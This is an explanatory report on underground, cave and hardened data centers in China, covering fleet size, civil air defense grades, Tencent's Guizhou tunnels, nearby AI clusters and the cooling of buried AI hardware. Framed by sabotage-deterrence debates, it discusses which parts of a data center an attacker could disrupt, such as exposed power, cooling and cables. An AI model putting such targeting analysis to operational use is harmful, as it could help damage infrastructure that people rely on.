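# Underground, cave and hardened data centers in China

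## What a hardened data center is and why it matters

A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, that houses computers and the equipment that powers, cools and connects them. A hardened data center is one built to survive an attack, or to keep working after one, using rock cover, thick concrete, blast doors or protected supplies. Armed forces have long put command posts in structures of this kind, and artificial intelligence has increased interest in the idea. In The Straits Times' *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* (2026), Andrew Stokols of Singapore Management University notes that Chinese policy documents tied computing power to national power even before ChatGPT appeared. Some strategists now propose that states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, a scheme they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If data centers may become targets,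 it matters which of them could withstand an attack.

China has the second-largest fleet of data centers, after the United States, and some of them are inside hills or below ground. The best known are Tencent's caves in Guizhou, a mountainous province in the southwest. Builders can choose a hill for reasons other than protection, such as cool air, so a data center in a cave is not necessarily bombproof.

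### The parts of a data center

The computers stand in server halls, in rows of racks that are each about the size of a large refrigerator. By 2027, one rack in an advanced data center could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and the agency expects it to rise a further fourfold by 2027.

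Electricity normally arrives from the grid through transformers. In an outage, batteries supply power for the first minutes, and then diesel generators take over. Chinese operators depend mainly on the grid because it is reliable, according to *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*, an analysis by Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues for the consultancy Rystad Energy.

Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, which has to get out of the building however thick the roof is. Moving it into outside air or water, called heat rejection, is expensive. Li Zhen, a professor at Tsinghua University, estimates in China Daily's *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center* (2026) that a conventional data center spends about a third of its electricity on cooling. Engineers express the overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the electricity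 a site draws divided by the electricity that reaches the computers. At a PUE of 1.5, a site draws 150 megawatts (MW) to run 100 MW of computers. China requires new large data centers to have a PUE of 1.25 or lower, and 1.2 or lower in the regions it has named as national computing hubs.

The remaining part is the network. Fiber-optic cables join the racks to one another and the site to its users.

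An AI accelerator is a chip, such as a graphics processor (GPU), built for the arithmetic of AI models, which consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Training a model means running batches of data through it and adjusting billions of internal values after each one. Training a leading model could plausibly take 10^26 operations. A single accelerator that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or nearly 8,000 years, to complete them, while 100,000 such accelerators would need 29 days.

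That calculation assumes the chips work together without delays, which never quite happens. Each chip handles part of the data or the model and must exchange results with the others at every training step, so one slow connection holds up the rest. Developers therefore place the chips close together and connect them with fast links. Inference, which means using a finished model to answer users' questions, depends less on those links because it splits into many small jobs that separate sites can handle. Training therefore creates large single targets for an attacker, which inference can avoid.

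### The size of China's fleet

*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, September 2026) reports that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of fifteen. Working building by building for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi counted over 24 gigawatts (GW) across more than 1,000 facilities. Their count excludes about 20 GW of projects with delivery dates and another 30 GW that developers have only announced. The firm's figure for the United States at the end of 2026 is 56 GW.

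Selvaraju and colleagues give a larger figure of 32 GW at the end of 2025, rising to 40 GW by the end of 2026. Different definitions may account for part of the gap. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* tracks critical IT power, the power available to the computers themselves, whereas a figure for a whole site would include its cooling. But cooling does not explain the whole gap. China's very large facilities had an average PUE of 1.34 at the end of 2025, and at that ratio, a site total for 24 GW of computers is about 32 GW, well short of 40 GW.

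Official statistics are closer to the higher estimate. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports that the government counted 13.73 million standard racks at the end of 2025. Each standard rack represents 2.5 kilowatts, so the total capacity is about 34 GW.

All of these totals include machines that store files and run websites. Selvaraju and colleagues attribute 39 percent of 2026 capacity, or a little under 16 GW, to AI and high-performance computing (the heavy scientific work that supercomputers do). That figure is a rough measure of AI capacity, but a better one than their total.

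Much of China's new data center construction is in the north and west. In February 2022 the government launched Eastern Data, Western Compute, a program that moves computing from the developed east to rural regions with plentiful renewable power and lower temperatures, according to ICDS's *More Than Meets the AI* (2025). In Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia about 350 kilometers from Beijing, outside air cools the servers for nearly ten months of the year, electricity costs as little as 0.35 yuan (about 5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, and a signal reaches the capital in under 5 milliseconds, according to People's Daily Online's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026). Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, interprets the government's energy plan for 2026–2030 as an attempt to use surplus wind and solar power for computing. BloombergNEF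 figures in The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026) put more than half of the national project pipeline in the north and northwest, and the region could hold a third of working capacity by 2030. Both Ma and The Star attribute the move to power, land and climate, and neither gives fear of attack as a reason.

Irene and Nick, in *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk, think the move west is overstated. They point to official data from 2025 in which the leading provinces are Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu, all close to the big eastern cities, followed by Guizhou and Inner Mongolia. They also cite an estimate that electricity makes up only about 5 percent of the three-year cost of a 400 MW facility, because chips and construction cost much more. This is a good reason not to assume that cheap power will determine where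 data centers are built. It doesn't contradict the pipeline figures, which cover buildings still under construction.

### Five properties that are easy to confuse

A data center is underground if its server halls lie below the surface or inside a hill. The term describes only location, so an underground data center is not necessarily hardened.

A hardened facility is one whose structure and openings were designed and built to withstand a chosen weapon effect, such as a blast wave of a certain pressure. A stated protection grade, a blast door or an account of protected air intakes would be much stronger evidence of hardening than a photograph of a tunnel entrance.

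A concealed facility is one whose existence, location or purpose is unknown to outsiders. Few commercial data centers qualify, since their owners want customers. Huawei's largest data center, in Guizhou, is not concealed, even though it looks like a small European town with a clock tower and a many-arched bridge. The Straits Times has published a photograph of it.

Some of China's AI computing is in big cities rather than remote from them. Beijing Municipal Government's *Construction of Beijing Digital Economy Computing Power Center Completed* (2025) announces a large AI computing center in a core area of the capital's Chaoyang District.

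A fleet of data centers is dispersed when its computing is spread over enough separate sites that most of it keeps running if one is lost. Dispersal and remoteness are the pair most easily confused. Data centers moved from the edge of Beijing to the grasslands of Ulanqab are away from the capital, but many of them are close together. A single development zone there has 720,000 server racks, 460,000 of them in operation, according to Zhang (2026), in *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes, Ulanqab is emerging*. Another 22 projects are under construction in the zone.

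Dispersing data centers also does little good unless work can move between them. China's national platform for pooling computing can schedule 110,000 petaflops (a petaflop is 10^15 operations a second), according to CCPIT. That is about 7 percent of the 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing that the government counted at the end of 2025. Companies can also shift jobs among their own sites without the platform, so the share of computing that can move between sites could be higher.

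### Civil air defense grades

The nearest thing to a public measure of hardening in China is the official scale for shelters, which are built to protect people. 国家计委's *关于规范防空地下室易地建设收费的规定* (2000), a national notice on the fees builders pay when they put a shelter elsewhere, states that air defense basements are meant to reduce casualties by letting city residents take cover close to where they are. Many ordinary buildings have one as a result. In Shaanxi province, 陕西省人民防空办公室's *关于明确新建民用建筑修建防空地下室范围的通知* (2021) requires them under new non-production buildings in cities and exempts industrial production buildings.

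Lower grade numbers mean stronger protection, so grade 5 is stronger than grade 6. Conventional and nuclear weapons have separate scales, so "grade 6" is incomplete unless the scale is given. The Shenzhen National Defense Mobilization Office's draft standard for converting shelters to wartime use, *人防平战转换技术规范*, applies to works of grades 5 and 6 on each scale.

The national requirements for shelter doors, 国家人民防空办公室's *人民防空防护设备（防护门类）通用技术要求* (2024), cover equipment of grade 5 and below. Blast doors stop only blast waves, airtight doors stop only toxic agents, and airtight blast doors stop both. Air ducts have valves that slam shut when a blast wave arrives. To approve a door, testers subject it to a real or simulated explosion. The door passes if it still opens and closes afterward, shows no visible bending, and kept the pressure behind it below 30 kilopascals, about a third of normal atmospheric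 pressure.

The rules allow a pressure of 30 kilopascals behind the valves in the air ducts where people are sheltering, and 50 where nobody is. The lower limit protects people. A shelter grade does not indicate how much shock a rack of accelerators can withstand.

A shelter's full protection is also not always in place. The door requirements allow removable sills that workers fit only when war is near, and the Shenzhen draft exists because shelters need conversion. Beijing's regulation, 北京市人民政府's *北京市人民防空工程建设与使用管理规定* (1998), lets whoever paid for a shelter use it in peacetime and keep the income. A company could in principle run servers in one. With the doors shut, the servers would have the protection of the shelter's grade, provided the cooling still worked.

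Both scales stop well short of the earth-penetrating weapons that people usually have in mind when they talk about attacking a bunker. The national design code for air defense basements, *人民防空地下室设计规范* (2005), has an appendix on the loads from a conventional weapon exploding at ground level outside the shelter. Chinese military engineers treat weapons that burrow before exploding as a separate problem. In *Calculation Theory and Method of Safety Layer Thickness*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) start from the earth-penetrating weapons that foreign forces have in service. They convert a burst into an equivalent fully enclosed explosion, calculate how far the damage spreads through the rock, and derive the minimum thickness of rock that a deep installation needs. They find that the damage reaches farther where the rock is already under high natural stress. A cave chosen for its cool air has not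 been assessed in this way.

### Hard cases

Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones, has a data center in Guizhou with a "green tunnel", which is a wind tunnel rather than a bunker. WGBH's *A Remote Chinese Province Uses Its Climate To Grow A Big-Data Industry* (2017) reports that its designer, Ray Chan, placed it between two mountains so that moving air would cool 6,000 servers for free. According to DIGITIMES, the tunnel has room for 12 containers of 504 servers each, needs no extra air conditioning, and uses 30 to 35 percent less power than an average data center. The opening that admits the wind would also admit a blast wave. The site is remote, but it is not concealed, and no published evidence shows that it is hardened.

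The city computing center in Xiong'an, a new city that the government is building in Hebei province, is harder to classify. Its main machine rooms are underground, according to *国家绿色数据中心先进经验与典型案例之三*, an official collection of model green data centers. The collection describes this as part of an energy-saving design that uses natural cold, with a PUE of 1.18 in the winter of 2023, and doesn't mention protection. Building underground is common in the city. *Xiong'an accelerates smart-city buildout* (Wan and Zhang, 2025) describes underground works about 20 meters below one district. The center, a landmark shaped like a human eye, runs government services and a virtual model of the city, according to People's Daily's *Digital infrastructure powers Xiong'an, China's 'city of future'* (2026).

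So the center is underground and plainly not concealed, but it is unclear whether it is hardened. Hebei has a design standard for underground space that doubles as civil air defense, 河北省住房和城乡建设厅's *城市地下空间兼顾人民防空要求设计标准* (2018). The machine rooms could conceivably meet it, but no public source shows that they do. The standard concerns sheltering a city, so meeting it would not show whether the rooms could withstand penetrating weapons.

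China's undersea data centers are the loosest fit for the term "hardened data center." Each cabin off Hainan, an island province in the far south, sits 35 meters down and holds up to 500 servers, according to MERICS's *China is commercializing energy-efficient underwater data centers*. A very large data center on land holds more than 10,000. The Shanghai project, which began operating in May 2026, draws its power directly from offshore wind farms and has a planned capacity of 24 MW, a thousandth of the SemiAnalysis total for the country. Both projects are underwater so that seawater can cool the servers. Li Zhen expects cooling to take about a tenth of such a center's electricity instead of a third.

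These underwater cabins are not visible from shore, but their owners have advertised them publicly. Their hulls keep out seawater at a steady pressure, which is different from resisting an explosion, and no published source describes them as armored. MERICS notes that maintenance may require lifting a whole module to the surface, so a fault that a technician on land would fix in an afternoon could take a cabin out of service for much longer.

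### What an attacker might want

"Disabling" a data center can mean destroying its chips, interrupting their operation, or delaying the national AI program that depends on them. Hardening affects each of these outcomes differently.

Destruction is measured in accelerators lost. Losing them matters more in China than losing a building, because buildings are quick to replace there and chips are not. A roof that saves only the chips therefore still saves the part that is hardest to replace. Everlyn and colleagues find that China routinely delivers a 100 MW data center in under 12 months, and Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) reports that a modular one in Ulanqab can be ready in 100 days. Vacancy rates are also high, so partly empty halls could take rescued equipment. Export restrictions, however, limit the accelerators China can buy, and SemiAnalysis'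 *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* describes a country with no shortage of power, "just Silicon Constraints". Huawei is the leading domestic supplier, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, to limit its output.

If a cluster of 100,000 accelerators stops for a week, the developer loses 700,000 chip-days of computing time but no chips. Training programs save copies of their progress at intervals, so the developer can resume from the last copy, losing the downtime and any work done since that copy. Rock over the server hall does little to prevent such interruptions if the power lines, cooling equipment or cables outside it are exposed.

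Delay to a national program is measured by how many months late its results arrive, and it is the hardest of the three to cause or predict. It depends on what share of the country's accelerators the attack affects, whether other sites can take over the work, and what happens to staff and saved models, which may not be in the building. Some of the computing is also outside China. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that Chinese companies are on course to lease close to 4 GW abroad by 2029. These companies also rent hundreds of thousands of GPUs from Western cloud providers. Hardening sites in China does not protect this foreign capacity, though its owners could cut off access without an attack. Destroying thousands of accelerators might barely slow a program that had spare ones elsewhere, while an attack that destroyed none could delay it by months if it stopped the only cluster large enough for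 the next training run.

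## Tencent's cave data center and the other sites in Guizhou

Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat, owns China's best-known cave data center, Gui'an Qixing ("Seven Stars"). It is in Gui'an New Area, a development zone next to Guizhou's capital, Guiyang. Its tunnels are under a hill and have civil air defense doors. But most of the planned center is outside the tunnels, and most of Gui'an's known AI computing is in ordinary buildings that belong to other companies.

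### Five tunnels in a hill

Construction began in 2017. South China Morning Post's *Tencent builds giant bomb shelter in remote Chinese province Guizhou* gives June as the starting month, while Guiyang Municipal People's Government's *Gui'an's Tencent Qixing Data Center wins National Quality Engineering Award* (2024) gives September. The earlier date may refer to site preparation and the later to the main works. The builders, led by Gui'an Industrial Development Holding Group, finished digging within four months. The hill is about 100 meters high and has five tunnels, each tall enough for two floors, with a combined space of over 30,000 square meters. Data Center Dynamics reported in 2018 that the builders combined new excavation with natural caves, but the city's account mentions only excavation.

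The equipment came as prefabricated modules resembling shipping containers, a Tencent design called T-Block. Vertiv was the contractor that installed all the electrical and mechanical equipment in the tunnels. Its case study, *腾讯贵安七星T-Block数据中心*, describes how workers assembled and tested the modules in a factory, then stacked them on site. This method helps explain the project's speed. Trial operation began on May 28, 2018, according to Jiefei Liu of the news site TechNode, and the builders completed the center in July 2020.

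Tencent revealed the project on April Fools' Day 2018 by announcing a goose farm run by AI. According to Data Center Dynamics, the company promised goose face recognition and goose-to-Chinese translation. State television then showed the real tunnels nationwide. So the site is not concealed, although Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, has said that mountains can hide a data center's structure. Vertiv also lists "high concealment" as a feature, meaning that the core equipment is inside the hill and runs unattended.

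### How much of the center is underground

Published figures for the site's total area fall into two groups. Shine's *Tencent opens big data center in Guizhou* gives 513,000 square meters, which matches Vertiv's figure of about 770 mu (a mu is a fifteenth of a hectare) and is close to the city's 776 mu. Xinhua's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023) and Liu give 470,000 square meters. None of them explains the difference. The smaller figure may leave out part of the land, such as the staff and research area that Vertiv counts within the site. The tunnels' floor space equals about 6 percent of the site's area on either figure.

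Xinhua and the Guiyang government give different server counts, almost certainly because the city's figures cover only the tunnels. Xinhua reports that the center can hold 300,000 servers, one-sixth of them, or 50,000, in the tunnels. The Guiyang government gives a total of 50,000 servers and a built area of about 30,000 square meters, for an investment of 820 million yuan. That server count and area both match the tunnels alone. The remaining 250,000 places belong to what Vertiv calls the expansion outside the caves.

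*Small and Close or Big and Far Away* (Zhang 2024), an essay based partly on a visit to Gui'an, places all 300,000 servers in the caverns and cites Xinhua for the number. Xinhua's article contradicts that placement, which overstates the protected capacity sixfold.

The 300,000 figure is also a plan, and *聚焦2026数博会｜“中国数谷”的十二年之变* (母, 2026) still describes it as one eight years after the center opened. Tencent has not published how many servers are running in the tunnels or on the surface. If it has built little of the surface expansion, the tunnels could hold well over a sixth of the servers now in use at the site.

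Tencent Cloud has over two million servers worldwide, according to Cailian Press's *腾讯云正加快全球数据中心建设* (2026). Even at full capacity, the tunnels of Tencent's cave data center would hold at most 2.5 percent of them.

### The "bomb shelter" label

The "bombproof" label comes from a 2018 state television report. According to the South China Morning Post, the report showed a large red metal gate at each tunnel entrance and said the gates met the highest standards of civil air defense. The newspaper concluded that this "essentially makes" the whole complex a giant bombproof shelter. That conclusion goes well beyond what the report said about the gates, and it also covers a planned surface expansion that would hold five times as many servers as the tunnels.

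In its case study, Vertiv describes the center itself, not only the gates, as built to a high national civil air defense grade. This is a broader claim than the television report makes. Vertiv helped design the center, so it should know, but the case study is also advertising, and "high" is not one of the numbered grades on the official scales.

Other descriptions are just as vague. The Guiyang government calls Qixing the "highest-level protected data center in China" and attributes this to the mountain's resistance to explosions. Guizhou Daily's *数据安全，贵州给你百年承诺* (2026) quotes Zhu Hua, a former technical director for Tencent's data centers, who called it the country's first "special high grade" data center and perhaps the safest in the world. The newspaper doesn't report who awarded this grade or what a building must do to earn it, though it sounds like an official rating. The only number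 in the article is a seismic design level of 9, which concerns earthquakes rather than explosions.

No public source gives a numbered civil air defense grade for Qixing on either the conventional or the nuclear scale. Public sources also don't give the thickness of the rock above the server halls, which is different from the height of the hill. In 2022, Gui'an published a guide to building data centers that includes civil air defense rules and sets a design life of 100 years for cave centers, twice the usual figure. Qixing was finished two years earlier, so the guide is not evidence of how it was built.

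The tunnels can still be called hardened, because state television, the main equipment contractor and the city government all describe protection against blast or bombing as part of the design, and no published evidence contradicts these accounts. How strong a weapon the tunnels could withstand is unknown. No source claims such protection for the surface buildings.

### Why Tencent dug into a hill

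Most of the published reasons for the project explain why Tencent chose Guizhou, but not why it built in tunnels. Jiao Delu, chief engineer of the provincial big data administration, told Xinhua that a data center in Guizhou saves about 58 percent on electricity bills compared with one on the southeast coast. The province is far from major earthquake zones. It also offered companies tax incentives and cheap hydropower, and it spent 18 billion yuan on data transmission, software and IT services in 2017. A company can get all of these advantages in an ordinary building, as several of Tencent's neighbors do.

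Cooling is a somewhat better explanation for the tunnels. Government inspectors recorded a maximum PUE of about 1.1 at Qixing, meaning that overheads added at most about a tenth to the computers' electricity use. But much of that efficiency comes from the climate and the machinery. The average temperature in Gui'an is about 14°C, and state television reported that natural air flow could help cool the center for about 70 percent of the year. Vertiv installed coolers of a kind that also works above ground. They pass heat to the outside air without letting that air into the halls, and Vertiv calculates that they use 27 percent less energy than a conventional chilled-water system.

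China Telecom, one of the country's three big state-owned operators, estimates that building in a cave by itself lowers PUE from 1.3 to 1.2, according to Guizhou Daily. That saves 7.7 percent of a data center's electricity, which is useful but small compared with the savings from moving to Guizhou.

The need for a safe place to keep data best explains the tunnels. Shine describes Qixing as a backup for disaster recovery, a site that can restore data and services after another fails. Such a site should be unlikely to fail at the same time as the main one. Tencent is based in Shenzhen, on a coast exposed to typhoons, so an earthquake-resistant hill far inland is a sensible place for a backup. Ma said in 2018 that the company was digging in Guizhou to build the country's safest data center and would store its "best, most vital data there." Public bodies have come to the province for similar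 reasons. 天眼新闻's *聚焦2026数博会｜东数西算，贵州算明白了三件事* (2026) lists backup centers for the national market regulator and the Ministry of Water Resources among the projects that have signed up.

The civil air defense gates are the best evidence that Tencent also built the site to survive a war. A company worried only about heat and earthquakes would have little use for them, so somebody involved in the design presumably considered bombing or a large explosion. There is also a local precedent in the Third Front, a program that, as Zhang recounts, built industry in Guizhou and other parts of China's interior from the 1960s because the leadership feared an attack on the coast.

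However, Tencent has published no statement giving war as a reason, and it planned to put five-sixths of the servers outside the tunnels. Zhang, who draws the parallel with the Third Front, says today's data centers are in Guizhou because of its low earthquake risk, cool weather and cheap energy. The evidence fits a vault for critical records, whose designers planned for several dangers, including attack. There is little evidence that Tencent meant to keep its services running through a war, let alone AI training.

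Local promoters of cave data centers now talk about protection more openly. A June 2026 article in Guizhou Daily opens with an outage that hit Amazon's cloud servers in the Middle East that March, and warns that outdoor air conditioners and generators are fragile when conditions around them become unstable. The provincial government's plan for 2026–2030 instead promotes cave construction, along with energy-saving technology and the reuse of waste heat, as a way to cut carbon emissions, according to China National Radio's *喀斯特群山筑算力高地 绿电托举数字新局* (2026). Security may well matter more to the next cave data center than these documents can show it did to Tencent in 2017.

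### Are there AI accelerators in the tunnels?

No public source reports AI chips in Tencent's tunnels. Xinhua says the tunnels store the company's most crucial data, which disks and ordinary processors can handle. The closest to a contrary claim is a passage in Guizhou Daily, which says servers inside the province's mountains support payment systems, city management and the continuous training of large AI models. The passage doesn't name any facility, chip or model.

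Two technical details leave open the possibility of AI computing in the tunnels. Vertiv customized the air conditioning for racks with high power density, although a dense rack in 2018 drew far less power than an advanced AI rack does today. Electricity consumption at Tencent's Gui'an center also rose by 517 percent in 2024, according to local figures. AI computing could explain the increase, but so could tens of thousands of ordinary servers, and the figures cover both the tunnels and the surface facilities together.

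Tencent could also replace old modules with new ones that contain accelerators. This would not give it 50,000 AI servers, because an AI server uses many times as much power as a storage server.

The tunnels could be useful for AI even without accelerators. A trained model is a set of files, and a vault for a company's most valuable data is an obvious place to keep a copy. If an attack destroyed a surface site, Tencent could load the copy onto machines elsewhere. The copy would take up a tiny fraction of the space needed to train the model.

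### The cluster around the caves

Gui'an's AI computing capacity grew nearly sixfold in 28 months. In July 2024 the area had 95,800 AI chips with a combined capacity of 30.7 exaflops, according to China Daily's *Gui'an pioneers in sustainable development of data centers* (2024). That averages about 320 trillion operations a second per chip. A local newspaper put the total above 90 exaflops in August 2025, and China National Radio reports that it exceeded 180 by November 2026.

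Some sources give computing totals for Gui'an, others for Gui'an and Guiyang together or for the whole province. The totals differ little because nearly all of Guizhou's computing is in one cluster. 母 gives 174 exaflops for Gui'an and Guiyang in July 2026. In August, Guizhou TV's *智算涌流，聚数成势！* (2026) gave 176 exaflops and over 420,000 AI chips for the province.

Guizhou had roughly 9 percent of China's AI computing power in 2025. CGTN's *China's 'digital valley' reports computing power surge in 2025* (2026) puts the province above 150 exaflops that year, over 90 percent of it for AI. The government's national total for AI computing at the end of the year was 1,590 exaflops. Guizhou's share may fall, since the province's next target is 300 exaflops, while Xinhua's *算力网建设为中国西部撑起数字未来* (2026) reports a national target of 9,800 by 2030. If Guizhou only reached 300 by then, its share would be about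 3 percent.

Huawei's campus has the largest documented concentration of AI chips in Gui'an. It held over 110,000 of the company's Ascend accelerators by October 2024, according to 母. China Daily had counted fewer in all of Gui'an three months earlier, so Huawei's campus probably had most of the cluster's accelerators at the time. The campus also has the largest installation of the CloudMatrix 384, a Huawei system that links 384 accelerators to work on one job.

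All of this is above ground, in the imitation European town that Huawei opened in December 2021. Zhang gives the campus's area as almost 75 acres and its design capacity as nearly a million servers, over three times the number planned for Qixing. Huawei, which has the most AI chips in Gui'an, had the same hills and climate available as Tencent and apparently considered going underground. In 2018, Data Center Dynamics reported a plan to put a Huawei data center in caves near Tencent's, citing state television and a Guizhou government social media account. No later source describes such a facility.

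China Telecom's campus is the other large AI site with published figures. According to Guizhou TV, it has 15,000 racks, 120,000 servers and over 20 exaflops of computing power, about 11 percent of the provincial total. The campus had only 2 petaflops of AI capacity when the national program to move computing west began in 2022. China Mobile and China Unicom, the other two big state operators, have campuses nearby. Xinhua describes the province's data centers as rows of buildings that look like ordinary factories. It also reports that computing in Guizhou has supported the training of Kimi, DeepSeek and Huawei's Pangu models.

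Apple's $1 billion center runs entirely on renewable electricity and hosts iCloud, the service that stores iPhone users' photos and backups. Apple handed operation of iCloud in China to a local partner in 2018, under a law that requires Chinese users' data to stay in the country.

More than 400,000 servers were running in Guizhou in October 2026, according to Science and Technology Daily's *擦亮大数据“金字招牌”* (2026). If Tencent's tunnels were full, they would hold up to an eighth of these servers. They could hold none of the province's AI accelerators.

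### Other cave data centers

Xinhua, the Guiyang government and the provincial press all call Tencent's cave data center the first in China, but none explains how anyone checked. No public source describes an earlier civilian center with its server halls in excavated caverns. Foxconn's wind tunnel in Guizhou is older, but it is not a cave. If the military had already equipped caves with computers, that might never have become public. The claim is reasonable if it means the first publicly known large commercial cave data center.

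There is better evidence of AI computing inside a mountain at a much smaller site in neighboring Sichuan. In December 2025, an AI computing center opened there in old construction tunnels at the Lianghekou hydropower station. CGTN's *China launches high-altitude cavern intelligent computing center* (2025) presents the center as a way to combine clean power with naturally steady temperatures, reports a PUE of 1.2, and mentions no protection against weapons.

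State television reported that Lianghekou has 2,000 Chinese-made chips and a capacity of 60 exaflops. That would be 30 petaflops per chip, about 70 times the average in Guizhou, so the capacity figure must be an error or use a very different measure. At Guizhou's average, 2,000 chips would provide a little under one exaflop. Lianghekou shows that Chinese operators are willing to put accelerators in tunnels, but so far these add very little to the national total.

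Guizhou wants to convert more old air-raid shelters into data centers. Provincial officials are surveying about 230 shelters left over from the Third Front and consider 150 of them reusable. According to Guizhou Daily, converting one would cost 60 percent less than building a new data center and take 12 months less. The newspaper calculates that ten conversions by 2030 would make room for 200,000 standard racks and 400,000 servers, eight times the capacity of Tencent's tunnels.

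At 2.5 kilowatts per standard rack, those ten sites would support about 500 megawatts of computing, or between 1 and 2 percent of China's current data center capacity, depending on whose total one uses. This is only an illustration of what the province could do, since the newspaper names no sites, companies or budgets. The shelters would provide some protection, but they were designed decades ago for people, and the survey results published so far do not include their protection grades.

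## Heat, power, space and cost underground

Tencent's tunnels show that a company can run ordinary servers inside a hill, but it is less clear whether anyone could do the same with the machines that train leading AI models. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, argue that developers cannot easily bury frontier AI data centers to protect them from bombs and missiles, because the sites are "so large and heat-emitting". They give no figures to support this claim, which matters to their argument because a threat of sabotage works only against a project that the attacker can reach.

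Besides heat and size, a builder would worry about power, cost and time. A convenient test case is a site with 100 MW of computers, which could run about 64,000 of Huawei's newest accelerators. The largest underground data center described below is nearly that big. Frontier campuses are bigger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that one campus in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by TikTok's owner ByteDance, has 221 MW of computers, and projects 700 MW by the third quarter of 2027.

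### Getting the heat out of the hill

Computers that draw 100 MW give off 100 MW of heat, and air or water has to carry it away. The flow this takes, in cubic meters per second, is

V = P / (ρ × c × ΔT)

where P is the heat in watts, ρ is the density of the air or water, c is the energy needed to warm one kilogram of it by 1°C, and ΔT is how much it warms on the way through.

A cubic meter of air weighs about 1.2 kilograms at sea level, and each kilogram takes about 1,005 joules to warm by 1°C. If the air warms by 12°C, the site needs roughly 7,000 cubic meters of air a second. On Guizhou's plateau, where the air is thinner, it needs nearly 8,000. If the air moves at 10 meters a second, the intake ducts need a combined cross-section of 700 to 800 square meters, and the exhaust ducts need the same.

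For comparison, the tunnels at Intacture, a new data center in an Italian mine, are 12 meters wide and 7 meters high, according to Provincia autonoma di Trento's *Inaugurato a Predaia il primo data center in una miniera attiva* (2026). It would take eight to ten tunnels of that size to bring the air in, and as many again to take it out. Fans could push the air faster through fewer tunnels, but the pressure they must supply rises with the square of the speed.

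Water carries about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air. If the water warms by 10°C, the site needs only 2.4 cubic meters of it a second. At 2 meters a second, that flow fits in a pipe about 1.2 meters across, with a second pipe for the return. Chinese engineers already dig longer and wider tunnels than these pipes need. Huang (2026) reports that builders of the Langjiang hydropower station in Guangdong bored a drainage tunnel 5 kilometers long and 3.5 meters in diameter, which would be wide enough for both pipes.

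Hendrycks and Khoja are right about data centers that blow outside air through their halls. Huawei partly cools its Gui'an campus this way, filtering cold outdoor air, passing it through the equipment rooms and releasing it at the roof. That design would need enormous shafts to work inside a hill.

But the newest AI hardware depends much less on air. DatacenterDynamics reports that liquid provides over 90 percent of the cooling in Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks, and will provide all of it in a later design called Kyber. Manufacturers switched to liquid because air doesn't easily cool such dense equipment, but the change also makes the equipment easier to house underground.

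Some Chinese hardware still needs both liquid and air cooling. Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD Product Specifications* lists both for the company's latest AI cabinet. The air doesn't have to come from outside, because pipes of cold water can repeatedly cool the same air inside the hall.

The Lefdal Mine Datacenter, in a former mine in western Norway, already works like this. It is 700 meters inside a mountain and has 80 MW of capacity in use, according to BeBeez's *Data mining* (2025). Cold water chills the air for racks of up to 50 kilowatts, and direct liquid cooling serves racks of up to 300 kilowatts. Twelve heat exchangers on one level, with a combined capacity of 90 MW, transfer the heat to fjord water. This capacity is close to the 100 MW example, and the site uses equipment that operators can buy today.

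### Why the heat still needs somewhere to go

The pipes only move the heat out of the hill. Lefdal is next to a fjord 500 meters deep, with water at 8°C. Green Mountain, another Norwegian operator, cools a former NATO ammunition store with fjord water from a depth of 100 meters, according to DLA Piper's *Military to Market* (2026). An inland site in China would need a river, a lake or a cooling plant to absorb the heat.

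A river flowing at 24 cubic meters a second would warm by about 1°C if it took all the heat from a 100 MW site. Cooling towers, which work by evaporation, would use up to about 3,500 cubic meters of water a day to remove the same heat. Dry coolers, which are large radiators with fans, use no water. They need as much air as air-cooled halls do, but they stand outdoors, so the air doesn't have to pass through rock.

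Warmer cooling water makes the outdoor equipment simpler. NVIDIA designed its Vera Rubin racks for liquid at 45°C, which is hotter than the outside air almost everywhere, so radiators can usually cool it without refrigeration. Older equipment that needs cold air is harder to cool. Intacture uses the mountain's cool surroundings to avoid mechanical cooling for about 75 percent of the year, so it presumably needs refrigeration for the rest.

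The rock itself provides little cooling. Pipeline, a telecoms trade magazine, cites a claim by the storage company Iron Mountain that the limestone at one of its sites absorbs up to 1.5 British thermal units per hour per square foot (4.7 watts per square meter). At this rate, 100 MW would need 21 square kilometers of rock surface, about 700 times the floor area of Tencent's tunnels. The rate is optimistic for continuous use, since rock conducts heat slowly and the layer nearest the hall soon warms up. A cave at a steady 12°C suits a few storage servers, but its temperature barely matters to an AI cluster.

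Stored water would absorb heat better than rock, but only for a limited time. Intacture's builders dug out 63,000 cubic meters of rock. A reservoir of that volume could absorb 100 MW for about 22 hours if the water warmed by 30°C. After that, the heat would again have to leave the hill.

### How much computing fits in a cave

Hendrycks and Khoja's point about size made more sense when data centers held ordinary servers. China's official standard rack represents 2.5 kilowatts, so 100 MW of servers would need 40,000 racks. At 130 kilowatts per rack, which is typical of recent AI equipment, they would need about 770.

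Individual designs vary, as the table shows. The figure for the GB200 rack comes from Shilov's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, and the range for its successor comes from Hashrate Index. Nvidia plans to launch the Kyber rack in the second half of 2027.

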